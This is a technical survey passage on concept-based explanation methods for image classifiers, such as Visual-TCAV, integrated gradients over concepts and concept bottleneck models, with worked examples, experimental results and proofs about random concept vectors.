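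The method starts with a CAV, computed as a difference of means and then averaged over all positions. The resulting pooled vector has one entry $v_i$ per feature map, which is large if that map responds to the concept anywhere in the image. Weighting the feature maps by these entries gives the concept map:

$$M_p = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i v_i A_{pi}\Big)$$

De Santis and colleagues rescale this map so that 0 is a typical strong response to random pictures and 1 is a typical strong response to the concept's example pictures, and they clip values outside that range. Scaling each map by its own minimum and maximum would highlight something even in images without the concept. The concept map does not depend on any class, so it shows where the network detects stripes, whether or not stripes affect the prediction.

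The concept's contribution to class $k$ takes five more steps:

1. Apply IG to the feature maps, with the class logit as the output and all-zero feature maps as the baseline. Every map gets an attribution at every position.
2. Set the negative attributions to zero. Rescale the positive ones so that they add up to the class's rise in logit above the baseline, divided by the largest rise of any class. For the class whose logit rises most, the total is 1.
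3. Set the negative entries of the pooled vector to zero and divide the others by the largest, which gives weights $\hat v_i$ between 0 and 1.
4. Weight the attributions by $\hat v_i$, multiply by the rescaled concept map $\hat M_p$, and sum:

$$\text{score} = \sum_p \hat M_p \sum_i \hat v_i \, \widehat{\text{IG}}_{pi}$$

5. Average the scores over many images of the class, usually 200, for a global explanation.

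When only some images of a class contain a concept, De Santis and colleagues average over just those images. For example, they measured "pews" on church interiors and "steeple" on exteriors. The result measures how much pews count when they are visible, but not how often the class relies on them.

The scores for single images can help explain mistakes. One network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit on Visual-TCAV's scale. In a network trained to classify celebrities by gender, "lipstick" and "beard" both contributed substantially, which suggests a possible bias.

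In these experiments, using average feature maps instead of zeros as the baseline changed scores by only 0.009 to 0.017 on average, depending on the network, and hardly changed the ranking of images by score. But De Santis and colleagues tested only one concept per class, so the ranking of several concepts within a class could still depend on the baseline, as it does in the zebra example.

### Why the scores are not shares

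A Visual-TCAV score of 0.7 looks like 70% of the prediction, but the scores of different concepts can add up to more than 1. Take a golf-ball image with two positions, the ball and the lawn, and two feature maps. After step 2, suppose the attributions are:

| Position | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0.2 |

"Dimples" has weights of 1 and 0.2 on the two maps, and its concept map is 1 on the ball and 0 on the lawn, so its score is 0.5 + 0.06 = 0.56. "Spherical" has the same concept map but weights of 0.8 and 1, so its score is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, which brings the total to 1.26. Both concepts get credit for the same activity on the ball, and adding "round" as a third concept would count much of it again without lowering the other two scores.

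De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not divide the prediction among the concepts, since concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. The scores therefore cannot show whether the list of concepts is long enough. In the example, the 0.2 on the lawn belongs to neither concept, but the total of 1.26 does not show this.

Step 2 also removes information by dropping the negative attributions. IG satisfies completeness, but the remaining attributions add up to the right total only because the method rescales them. Suppose one image has positive attributions totaling 3 and no negative ones, while another has positive attributions totaling 6 and negative ones totaling −3. The class's logit rises by 3 for both images, and if that is the largest rise of any class, both rescaled totals are 1. The user would not learn that the second image contained strong evidence against the class.

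### The test against TCAV

De Santis and colleagues tested Visual-TCAV on networks whose reliance on a concept they could measure, much as Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had done with printed captions. They trained five small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and added a tag, a coloured square with the letter C, T or Z, to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They then tested each network on 200 images per class with the wrong tag, such as a cucumber with a T. A network relies on the tag if it classifies that image as a taxi, and on the object if it still classifies it as a cucumber.

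Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training images rose, most quickly for cucumbers, which the networks mistook for taxis. In line with this shift, the Visual-TCAV score for "cucumber" fell and the score for the T tag rose. TCAV gave sensible results for the network trained without tags. For the other four, it gave high scores to both objects and tags, even though accuracy showed that the relative importance of objects and tags had changed a lot.

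In a second test, GPT-5 looked at explanations for 60 images from the 0% and 100% networks and judged whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98.3% of the time with Visual-TCAV, 71.7% with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, and 65.8% with ordinary IG heatmaps. The comparison favours Visual-TCAV because it supplied separate scores for the object and the tag, while a heatmap leaves the judge to interpret a single picture.

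De Santis and colleagues also removed concepts from larger networks by subtracting the part of the feature maps along the pooled vector, then restored them in steps. In one network, restoring the top-ranked concept raised the logit by an average of 4.23 over the steps, compared with 0.49 for the second and 0.02 for the third. The ranking therefore predicts which vectors affect the logit, but the test does not show that the vectors match their names, because it uses the same vectors as the explanation.

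### Tracing concepts from layer to layer

Visual-TCAV links a concept directly to a class, but the network may recognize a bird in steps, combining curves and textures into a beak and a chest, and then combining those into "bird". *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) extends IG to these intermediate steps with Generalized Integrated Gradients (GIG).

The method takes the activations at one position in a layer from each of 50,000 ImageNet images, favouring positions that contribute to the output so that sky and grass do not dominate. It clusters these activations and uses the centre of each cluster as a concept vector. It then writes the activations at every position as a sparse weighted sum of the concept vectors, where $s_{pq}$ is the score of concept $q$ at position $p$.

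To measure how much concept $q$ in an earlier layer contributes to concept $t$ in a later one, they scale all the earlier scores up from zero and track the later layer. Let $r_i(\alpha)$ be the later layer's activations at position $i$ when the earlier scores are at a fraction $\alpha$ of their actual values, and $v_t$ the vector for concept $t$, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\text{GIG}(q \to t) = \sum_p s_{pq} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial s_{pq}} \Big( \sum_i r_i(\alpha) \cdot v_t \Big) d\alpha$$

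This is integrated gradients with concept scores as inputs and a later concept as the output. In the last step, the output is the class instead. Since the clusters come from all classes, the graph can show which concepts classes share. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, one concept that Kim, Han and colleagues interpreted as "bird chest" contributed to both "house finch" and "junco".

To check the links, they deleted earlier concepts in order of their GIG scores and measured how quickly the later concept faded. It faded much faster than when they deleted concepts in random order. But random order is an easy benchmark, and they did not compare GIG with a measure that needs less computation, such as gradient times input. When they inserted concepts instead, the later concept sometimes rose above its original level and fell back only when they inserted concepts with negative scores. Some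 earlier concepts evidently suppress later ones, an effect that Visual-TCAV would discard.

### Finding what matters before naming it

If analysts choose the concepts, the explanation can miss concepts they did not think of. Concept IG, a method by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, avoids this by applying IG to the scores of discovered concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared pairs of networks using a version based on Xplique, a software library for explanations. They extracted 10 concepts per class from image patches and computed each concept's importance. They then tested whether the second network contained the same concept by trying to predict the concept's scores from that network's activations.

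The method worked in a test where the answer was known. One network was trained on bird photographs in which a pink square often marked the common eider, and another on photographs in which the square appeared at random across all species. The first network had a concept that responded to the square, and this concept could not be predicted from the second network's activations. Among standard networks, ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell that a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, seemed to lack.

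IG helped identify which differences between two networks affect their predictions. When Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one network's scores for a concept with imperfect predictions of those scores from the other network, the logits changed noticeably only if the concept had high IG importance. Some of this agreement between importance and effect on the logits is automatic, because the concepts came from the next-to-last layer, where little computation remains before the logits.

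Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, apply IG to individual units. For each unit, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. They then use IG to score every unit in the previous layer by its contribution to that unit on those patches, and keep the 16 with the largest absolute scores. They start from a class logit and repeat this down through the layers to build a tree of important units. After building the tree, they group units that respond to similar patches and ask GPT-4o to name the groups.

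Cao and colleagues checked the IG scores by switching off units in the earlier layer and counting how many of the later unit's 50 top patches changed. When they switched off single units, the correlation between this change and the IG score was above 0.6 in every layer they tested, and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet-50. The correlation fell as they switched off larger groups of up to 50 units. This would make sense if units compensate for one another, because adding their individual scores ignores how losing one unit changes the role of another.

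Cao and colleagues also used NeurFlow to find a shortcut in ResNet-50. Among the units that contributed to the class "bee", one group responded to pink petals and another to green backgrounds. Switching off either group changed the prediction on images that the network had wrongly classified as bees, while switching off random units had almost no effect. An earlier study had linked "bee" to flowers through words that recur in image captions, but that method could show only a correlation.

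*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses IG in a similar way to produce a short text. The method uses IG to pick the six units that contribute most to the predicted class, then optimises an artificial image to activate them strongly. A linear map translates the classifier's activations for this image into CLIP's space, where the method selects the closest phrases from a list of 130 that language and multimodal models proposed for the class. For a photograph of a cat among cushions, an older method that translated the whole photograph produced "cushions", while the new one produced "whisker spots".

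ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the artificial images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, but for 99% when the method picked units of a sparse autoencoder instead of the network's own units. The evidence for the phrases is weaker. Yamauchi and colleagues scored them mainly by their similarity to the artificial images, but the method had used the same images to select the phrases. The method also chooses only from phrases proposed for the predicted class, so almost any choice will sound reasonable. Some choices, such as "burrowing behavior" for a box turtle, describe nothing visible in a photograph.

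### Concepts that the network encodes but does not use

The bar network encoded colour but did not use it. ICS correctly gave colour a score near zero, because the network's output did not change along the colour direction.

This protection fails if the vector points slightly the wrong way. Suppose a logit equals the first of two activations, and colour lies exactly along the second. For activations of (3, 1), colour's true ICS from a zero baseline is 0. But if the example pictures also differ in something else, the learned vector might be (0.6, 0.8). Then

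$$\text{ICS} = (3 \cdot 0.6 + 1 \cdot 0.8) \cdot 0.6 = 1.56$$

and colour appears to supply about half of a logit that it does not affect. Such tilts are common, as the work of Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues on the training of CAVs showed.

Visual-TCAV can give a positive score to a direction the network doesn't use, even when the concept vector is exact. Suppose the logit is the sum of two feature maps with values 3 and 1 at a single position, and the concept vector is (1, −1). A step along this vector raises one map and lowers the other by the same amount, so the logit stays the same and ICS is 0. Visual-TCAV sets the negative entry to zero, which leaves weights of 1 and 0. The two maps have normalised attributions of 0.75 and 0.25, so the concept scores 0.75 if its concept map is at full strength. The score measures how much the feature maps associated with a concept contribute to the logit,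 and they may contribute for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Concepts that are not straight lines

ICS and Visual-TCAV both assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in activation space. Bai, Yeh and colleagues dispute this in *Concept Gradient* (2022). They let the concept be any differentiable function $g$ of the activations and ask how much the output changes per unit of change in $g$:

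$$\text{CG} = \frac{\nabla F \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}$$

This is TCAV's directional derivative up to a constant factor if $g$ is linear, but the relevant direction varies from image to image if $g$ is nonlinear.

For example, suppose the concept is the squared distance from the origin, $g = a_1^2 + a_2^2$, and the logit equals $g$. The concept then determines the logit completely, and CG is 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it is undefined. A fixed vector such as (1, 0) gives a directional derivative of $2a_1$, which is positive for images with $a_1 > 0$ and negative for images with $a_1 < 0$. If there are equal numbers of each, the TCAV score is 0.5, the same as for an irrelevant concept.

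The objection is sound in principle, but how much it matters depends on how nonlinear real concepts are in the chosen layer. A more flexible $g$ needs more labelled examples and can more easily learn something that merely occurs alongside the concept. CG is also a gradient at a single point, so it can miss a concept whose effect has levelled off, which is the problem IG addresses.

### Evidence from what is missing

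In the tag experiment, the network trained on 100% tagged images classified any picture without a C or a T as a zebra, whether or not it had a Z. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z tag a score of nearly zero, but it could not show that the actual reason for the prediction was the absence of the C and T tags.

*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies how networks use the absence of a concept as evidence. It defines a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the unit's activation. IG with a zero baseline easily misses this, because any input value that equals the baseline gets no attribution. In a toy network that detected whether an image contained a green pixel, IG attributed the answer "no green" to the red and blue pixels.

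To find out how common this is in real networks, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each unit most and pasted a small patch into a corner. They compared random patches with the patches that activated the unit least:

| Patch added | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 | −0.14 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 | −0.24 |

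The numbers are average activations in the last layer before the classifier. The least activating patches suppressed the units much more than random patches did, although the effect was smaller in the transformer. In the cases Hesse and colleagues examined, the suppressing patches often showed a class similar to the one the unit supported. For example, one unit that supported "Border Collie" responded negatively to parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog.

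To fix this, they also compute IG for a class on images of other classes. The missing concept is present in some of those images, where it gets a negative attribution. A method that discards negative values, such as Visual-TCAV, would still not show it.

This kind of evidence also matters for repairing networks. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. When they moved the patches to the malignant lesions in the test images, accuracy was 2%. A standard repair, which penalises attributions to the patch for the correct class during training, raised it to 41%. The network no longer used the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, but it still used the patch's absence as evidence of a malignant one. Also penalising the patch's attributions for the other class raised accuracy to 59%. On images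 without patches, this repair raised accuracy to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

For concept scores, changing the baseline can also show how the absence of a concept contributes to a prediction. Suppose the classifier head for "zebra" gives "spots" a weight of −2, the average image has a spots score of 0.5, and a particular zebra has a score of 0. Spots contribute nothing when the baseline is zero, but when the baseline is the average image they contribute −2 × (0 − 0.5) = 1, so the lack of spots counts towards "zebra". This works only if "spots" is on the list of concepts, and people listing concepts for a zebra are more likely to think of what it has than of what it lacks.

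## Can attribution show where in an image a concept was detected?

When a bottleneck model gives a photograph a high score for "white tail", a user may want to check that the score came from the tail. IG can attribute the score to individual pixels if the output $F$ is the concept score instead of a class logit. By completeness, the pixel attributions add up to the photograph's concept score minus the baseline image's score. The user can then compare the attribution map with the region that a person marked as the tail.

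Most of these comparisons use the bird dataset CUB because it records where the main body parts are in each photograph. It gives only a centre point for each part, not an outline.

### Maps for bird parts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, applied IG to bottleneck models trained end to end, so the backbone learned from the concept labels instead of staying frozen as in a post-hoc CBM. They used an image of random noise as the baseline. CUB treats each value of an attribute as a separate concept, so they averaged the maps for solid, spotted and striped wings into one map for "wing pattern", which covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", the IG map missed the leg, as did maps from the plain gradient and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

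Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that none of the concepts corresponded to anything meaningful in the image. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a handful of example maps without measuring how inaccurate the maps were. They also suspected that existing attribution methods may be poorly suited to bottleneck models.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, also trained their models end to end on CUB, and the models predicted about 95% to 97% of the concept labels correctly. For each concept tied to a body part, they measured the distance from the pixel with the highest attribution to the part's marked centre. They compared IG, the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output value and passes it backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share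 among the units that feed into it.

For most body parts, the IG map peaked about a third farther from the part than the LRP map did. The plain gradient did about as well as LRP. But LRP's peaks were still around 100 pixels from the part, in images 299 pixels wide. A map that always peaked at the centre of the image might have done just as well, because the centre is on average 114 pixels from a randomly chosen point, and bird parts tend to lie closer to the centre than random points do.

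The LRP maps generally covered the whole bird, with the eye as the most common hot spot. In a photograph of a Bewick's wren, the maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" were almost identical.

### Is the map wrong, or the model?

An attribution map can miss the part that a concept names for two reasons. The model may detect the concept from another part of the image. If nearly all white-tailed birds in the training data also have white bellies, a model can use the belly to score "white tail", and a map that highlights the belly is then correct. Alternatively, the model may use the tail while the attribution method highlights something else. IG with a black baseline, for example, gives a black leg no attribution even if the model relies on it.

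IG and LRP gave different distances for the same model, so the choice of method matters, but the measurements don't show which is more accurate. The measure uses only the single highest pixel, which puts IG at a disadvantage. IG's maps are grainy, so one stray pixel can decide the result, whereas LRP tends to spread relevance over groups of pixels.

Changing the image and measuring how the concept score responds avoids relying on an attribution method. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the part a concept refers to or a different part, and recorded how much the prediction for that concept changed each time. If the model predicts "tail colour" from the tail, hiding the tail should change the prediction much more than hiding the head. They used CUB and scenes from COCO, where the concepts were objects such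 as bowls and spoons, each marked with a box.

| Model | Images | Backbone | Change when own part is hidden | Change when another part is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | CUB | trained end to end | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free CBM | CUB | frozen (post-hoc) | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Standard bottleneck | COCO | trained end to end | 0.144 | 0.095 |

The changes are on a scale from 0 to 1. In both kinds of model, hiding the relevant part of a bird photograph had hardly more effect than hiding an irrelevant part. In one example, the model still predicted the tail's colour with the tail blacked out. The gap was larger for whole objects in COCO, but still modest.

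Black patches are unlike anything in the training data, so the patch itself may cause some of the change. But Raman and colleagues got similar results on CUB when they filled the patches with average colours, and a reaction to patches in general can't explain why the model did so well without the tail. So at least for birds, much of the misplacement comes from the models.

The labels make this unsurprising. The species-wide labels that Koh and colleagues made for CUB also cover birds whose legs are out of the picture, and they are the same for male and female mallards, which look quite different. A model can only get such labels right by inferring them from other features. Raman and colleagues also give a formula for how well this can work. Suppose there are $s$ clues of the form "if the belly is white, the tail is white", each wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time and each available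 in at least a fraction $\beta$ of the images. Then some predictor that uses only the clues has an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

Ten clues, each wrong 2% of the time and available in 30% of the images, would give an error of at most 0.02 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.05 without using the tail. This estimate is rough because the formula treats the clues as independent, and the features of real birds are not.

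### The playing-card experiment

Another way to separate the two causes is to keep the attribution method and change the training data. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, did this with artificial pictures of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the class was the poker hand. They again trained the models end to end, and all versions had concept accuracies above 99.9%.

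In one version of the data, the three cards were random. In another, they were chosen to make the poker hands equally common, which still allowed many combinations. In the LRP maps for both versions, the correct card usually received 70% to 80% of the positive relevance. Its share would be a third if the relevance were spread evenly over the three cards, and it was only 30% to 40% for a network trained without concept labels.

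A third version had one fixed set of three cards for each kind of hand, much as CUB has one set of concepts for each species. Most maps were now misplaced. The two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the network could recognise all three from any one of them. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two hands, and their maps were on the right card.

So LRP can highlight the right part of an image when the training data force the model to use that part, but concepts that always occur together are enough to produce misplaced maps. The experiment did not test IG in the same way, and playing cards are much easier to tell apart than the parts of a bird.

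In the same experiment, the map for the five of clubs highlighted that card, but so did the maps for the two cards that always appeared with it. The model apparently used the five of clubs to detect all three. A map in the right place is therefore weak evidence unless the maps for related concepts are in different places.

The results were less clear on real chest X-rays. Furby and colleagues compared outlines drawn by radiologists with maps from a different attribution method, Guided Grad-CAM. When concepts varied from patient to patient, the maps for different findings differed. Even for the best concept, though, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. When they kept only X-rays with the same set of findings, the maps for all the findings highlighted similar areas. Even when concepts varied, the models predicted only about 75% of the concept labels correctly, so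 poor maps may partly reflect poorly learned concepts.

Even when an attribution map highlights the right place, pixels elsewhere may still be able to change the concept score, because the map only shows which pixels counted in one image. Raman and colleagues trained networks on pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape in one place gave no information about the shape in another. For a seven-layer network, hiding the relevant shape changed the concept prediction by 0.500 and hiding another shape changed it by 0.052, so the network normally used the right place. Yet by searching for the most damaging change to the rest of the picture, the researchers could move the prediction from one extreme to the other.

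### Locating concepts in a post-hoc model

Most of the models above have backbones trained with concept labels. In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) tested PCBM, whose backbone is frozen. They used the usual 112 bird concepts and a convolutional network trained on CUB.

Their maps need no gradients. The backbone's activations are averages of its last feature maps over all positions, so one can weight the feature maps by the concept vector before averaging. With $A_{pj}$ for feature map $j$ at position $p$, $c_{ij}$ for the entries of concept vector $i$ and $d$ for the number of feature maps, the concept map is

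$$M_{ip} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{j=1}^{d} c_{ij}\, A_{pj}$$

Visual-TCAV's concept maps start from the same kind of weighted sum. The average of $M_{ip}$ over all positions equals PCBM's concept score up to a constant factor. Since the score is linear in the feature maps, IG from an all-zero baseline at this layer would give the same map up to a constant factor. Noisy gradients or a bad integration path therefore can't be the cause of a misplaced map.

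Aysel and colleagues score the maps with a concept location metric. It takes the most important concept for the prediction, measured by weight times score, and checks whether the centre of the matching body part falls inside the most strongly highlighted region of the image. They could match 89 of the 112 concepts to a body part. The last column below gives the hit rate for a randomly placed point.

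| Share of image highlighted | Part's centre inside | Random point inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

These results are poor, only slightly better than chance. The map for "grey leg" on a white-breasted nuthatch covered the whole body, and a map for "blue crown" highlighted the area around the leg.

The metric is lenient because it checks the body part but not whether the concept is true of it. If the top concept is "white throat" and the bird's throat is black, a map centred on the throat still counts as a hit. This leniency matters because the top concept was present in only 55% of the correctly classified images. The metric can also be strict, since a map that highlights the edge of a large wing but not its centre counts as a miss.

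Overlapping concept vectors can also mix one concept's map into another's. In the toy backbone with two activations, the stripes score is half the sum of both activations, and the hooves score is half the second activation. The stripes map therefore equals the hooves map plus half the map of the first activation, so stripes will seem to be detected at the zebra's feet even if the attribution is exact.

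The concept's location remains somewhat uncertain because each position in a deep feature map draws on a large area of the photograph. A high value at the leg's position may therefore come from pixels elsewhere. Tracing the score back to the pixels with IG would address this, but it would also introduce the problems with baselines and grainy maps.

### Building location into the bottleneck

Some newer models produce a map for each concept as part of the prediction, so they don't need a separate attribution method. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025), in *Show and Tell*, do this for a frozen backbone with SALF-CBM, which gets its location labels from CLIP. They draw a red circle on a training image at each point of a 7 × 7 grid, one at a time, and measure how well CLIP's vector for each circled image matches each concept. The circle shifts CLIP's response towards the marked area, so each concept's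 49 scores form a rough map of where it appears.

The concept projection then learns to reproduce these maps from the backbone's feature maps, applying the same linear formula at every position. Averaging each map gives the concept score, so the location and the score come from the same numbers. A sparse linear head then predicts the class. With a sparse head, accuracy was 74.4% on CUB and 75.3% on ImageNet, compared with 76.7% and 76.1% for the original networks.

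Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. They measured intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the object, divided by the total area the two cover. IoU averaged 58.3% for SALF-CBM, 46.6% for IG and 36.9% for LRP. LRP had come closer than IG on bird parts, so the ranking of attribution methods depends on the test.

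However, this comparison used a version of SALF-CBM trained with the ImageNet classes themselves as concepts, such as "an image of a goose". The result shows that the maps can locate a whole object, such as a goose, but doesn't show whether they can locate a part of it, such as the beak. A 7 × 7 grid is also coarse for small parts, and CLIP has to process 49 marked copies of every training image. Any errors CLIP makes in recognizing a concept carry over to the map.

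*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses human concept labels instead. It also keeps the image encoder frozen and computes a map for each concept. An attention layer then combines the maps with concept scores for the whole image and learns how much weight to give each. One of the training penalties discourages diffuse maps.

They tested it on RIVAL-10, which has about 26,000 images of ten kinds of objects, with outlines for 18 attributes such as horns and tails. The last column shows how much of the highlighted area lies inside the outline. Both measures also take classification accuracy into account.

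| Model | Source of maps | IoU with concept | Highlighted area inside outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, convolutional backbone | Grad-CAM | 6.2% | 21.6% |
| PCBM, transformer backbone | Grad-CAM | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS, a CLIP-based bottleneck | Grad-CAM | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | its own | 16.2% | 44.6% |

SL-CBM clearly outperforms PCBM but is roughly level with CSS, which has the higher IoU. The other models needed Grad-CAM to produce their maps, so the table compares combinations of model and mapping method. SL-CBM requires concept labels for training, which post-hoc methods are usually designed to avoid. Its concept scores also depend partly on the whole-image scores, so unlike in SALF-CBM, the map does not account for the entire score. The penalty needs tuning, because if it is too strong, the maps become so sparse that the model learns badly.

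Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, force each concept into a small area without any location labels. During training, they multiply each concept map by a bell-shaped mask centred on the map's own highest point $p^*$:

$$m_p = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p - p^* \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The width $\sigma$ shrinks during training, so the model gradually has to express each concept in one spot. On CUB, accuracy was only slightly lower than a standard network's (76.1% against 76.7%), and the mismatch between the maps and the marked body parts fell from 6.89 to 0.96. Part of that fall may reflect weaker activity, since the total activation in the maps also dropped by a third.

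The mask makes an attribution map more compact but doesn't ensure that it covers the right part of the image. If the map for "white tail" peaks on the belly, the mask narrows it to the belly. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are spuriously correlated, and that it assumes concepts are small and local, which backgrounds are not.

### Sending fewer units back to the pixels

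*OPTIMUS-Prime*, from June 2026, keeps IG but traces only a selected set of activations back to the pixels. The set must be sufficient for the prediction, meaning that as long as these activations keep their values, the predicted class stays the same whatever values the others take. It must also be minimal, meaning that removing any one activation from the set would break this guarantee.

The search needs a linear last layer and activations between 0 and 1. For a predicted class $k$, a rival class $r$ and a set $S$ of fixed activations, the smallest possible lead of $k$ over $r$ is

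$$\Gamma_r(S) = (b_k - b_r) + \sum_{j \in S} (w_{kj} - w_{rj})\, a_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \min(0,\, w_{kj} - w_{rj})$$

In the last sum, every activation that is free to vary takes its worst-case value, which is 0 if it favours $k$ and 1 if it favours $r$. The set $S$ is sufficient if $\Gamma_r(S)$ is positive for every rival $r$. The algorithm starts with all activations and removes them one at a time for as long as the remaining set is sufficient.

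Suppose a network distinguishes zebras from horses using three activations, for stripes, an upright mane and a saddle. The weight differences in favour of "zebra" are 4, 1 and −1, the activations are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the constants favour "horse" by 0.5. If only the stripes activation is fixed, the worst case for "zebra" has the mane at 0 and the saddle at 1. The total is then −0.5 + 4 × 0.9 + 0 − 1 = 2.1, which is positive, so the stripes activation alone guarantees "zebra". If nothing is fixed, the worst case is −1.5, so the guarantee requires the stripes activation to be fixed.

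The sets were large. On a task with cats, dogs and birds, the most thorough search kept an average of 354 of the network's 512 activations, and a faster one kept 372. A minimal set isn't necessarily the smallest, because the result depends on the order in which the search removes activations. The "concepts" are individual units without names, and the published tests don't measure whether the maps highlight the right part of the image.

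The requirement that activations stay between 0 and 1 excludes most standard networks, which use ReLU. *OPTIMUS-Prime* suggests estimating the range from data, which weakens the guarantee to a statistical one. PCBM's concept scores have no fixed range, so their range would also have to be estimated from data.

The guarantee also applies only to the activations. Keeping the highlighted pixels but replacing the rest of the photograph would generally change the selected activations, which could change the prediction.

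## Why do meaningless concepts also give accurate predictions?

A bottleneck model can classify images accurately even when its concepts have nothing to do with the images. Tapli and colleagues built linear bottleneck models for ImageNet100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, using either random strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law as concepts. Accuracy exceeded 85% with either vocabulary.

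In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues went further and used random vectors instead of words. For each "concept", they drew a random direction in activation space, scaled it to length 1 and froze it, then trained only the head. On CIFAR-100, with a CLIP backbone, accuracy rose with the number of random vectors and approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck. Post-hoc CBMs with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random vectors. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10, the bird photographs and a synthetic dataset.

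A bank of 800 concepts should therefore outperform 800 random vectors before its accuracy counts in favour of the concepts.

### Recovering the activations from random scores

A concept score is a weighted sum of activations, and enough different weighted sums determine the activations. The toy zebra image has activations (3, 1). If two arbitrary vectors, (1, 2) and (2, −1), replace the ones for stripes and hooves, and the scores are plain dot products, both scores are 5. The original zebra head was equivalent to weights of 0.75 and 0.95 on the activations. Weights of 0.53 and 0.11 on the new scores are equivalent to those same weights, so they give the same logit on this image, 0.53 × 5 + 0.11 × 5 = 3.2, and match the original head on every other image.

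A real backbone has hundreds or thousands of activations, but fewer random vectors can be enough if the activations don't fill the whole space. Suppose every image's activations were a multiple of (3, 1). One score would then identify an image's activations. With the vector (1, 2), a score of 5 means (3, 1) and a score of 10 means (6, 2). There is evidence for the manifold hypothesis, the idea that real activations lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

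Random projections keep such a surface largely intact because they roughly preserve distances. Let $r$ be a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and let $a$ and $a'$ be the activations of two images. The squared difference between their scores equals, on average, the squared distance between them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r \cdot a - r \cdot a')^2\big] = \lVert a - a' \rVert^2$$

One random vector gives a poor estimate of the distance, but the average over many gives a good one. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma turns this into a guarantee for a finite set of points, and Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a version that covers every point on a smooth surface. With probability $1-p$, and after rescaling, the projection changes no distance by more than a fraction $\epsilon$ if the number of vectors $N_c$ is of the order

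$$N_c = \mathcal{O}\left(\frac{m \,\log\!\big(d\,V R\,\tau^{-1}\epsilon^{-1}\big)\,\log(1/p)}{\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the dimension of the surface, $d$ is the number of activations, and $V$, $R$ and $1/\tau$ describe the surface's volume, regularity and curvature. The required number grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. If the projection preserves distances, different activations still have different scores, and a sufficiently flexible head could recover the activations from the scores. A linear head might not be able to do this if the surface is curved.

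### A proof for flat surfaces

If the surface is flat, one can write down the head that recovers the original predictions. Schmalwasser and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The activations lie in an $m$-dimensional linear subspace, so $a = Uz$, where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors and $z$ holds $m$ numbers.
2. The original classifier applies a weight matrix $W$ to the activations, followed by a softmax. This fits the usual post-hoc CBM, which replaces only the network's last layer.
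3. The scores are $s = \phi(Pa)$, where $P$ is a matrix of random normal numbers with $N_c \geq m$ rows, and $\phi$ is an invertible function that acts on each score separately.

Undoing $\phi$ gives $\phi^{-1}(s) = PUz$. Because $P$ is random, the $m$ columns of $PU$ are linearly independent with probability 1. The matrix therefore has a left inverse, written $(PU)^\dagger$, which recovers $z$ and then the activations:

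$$a = U (PU)^\dagger \phi^{-1}(s)$$

Feeding these into the original classifier gives the head

$$h(s) = \text{softmax}\big(W U (PU)^\dagger \phi^{-1}(s)\big)$$

In PCBM, $\phi$ leaves the scores unchanged, so a linear head with weights $WU(PU)^\dagger$ is enough to reproduce every prediction of the original classifier.

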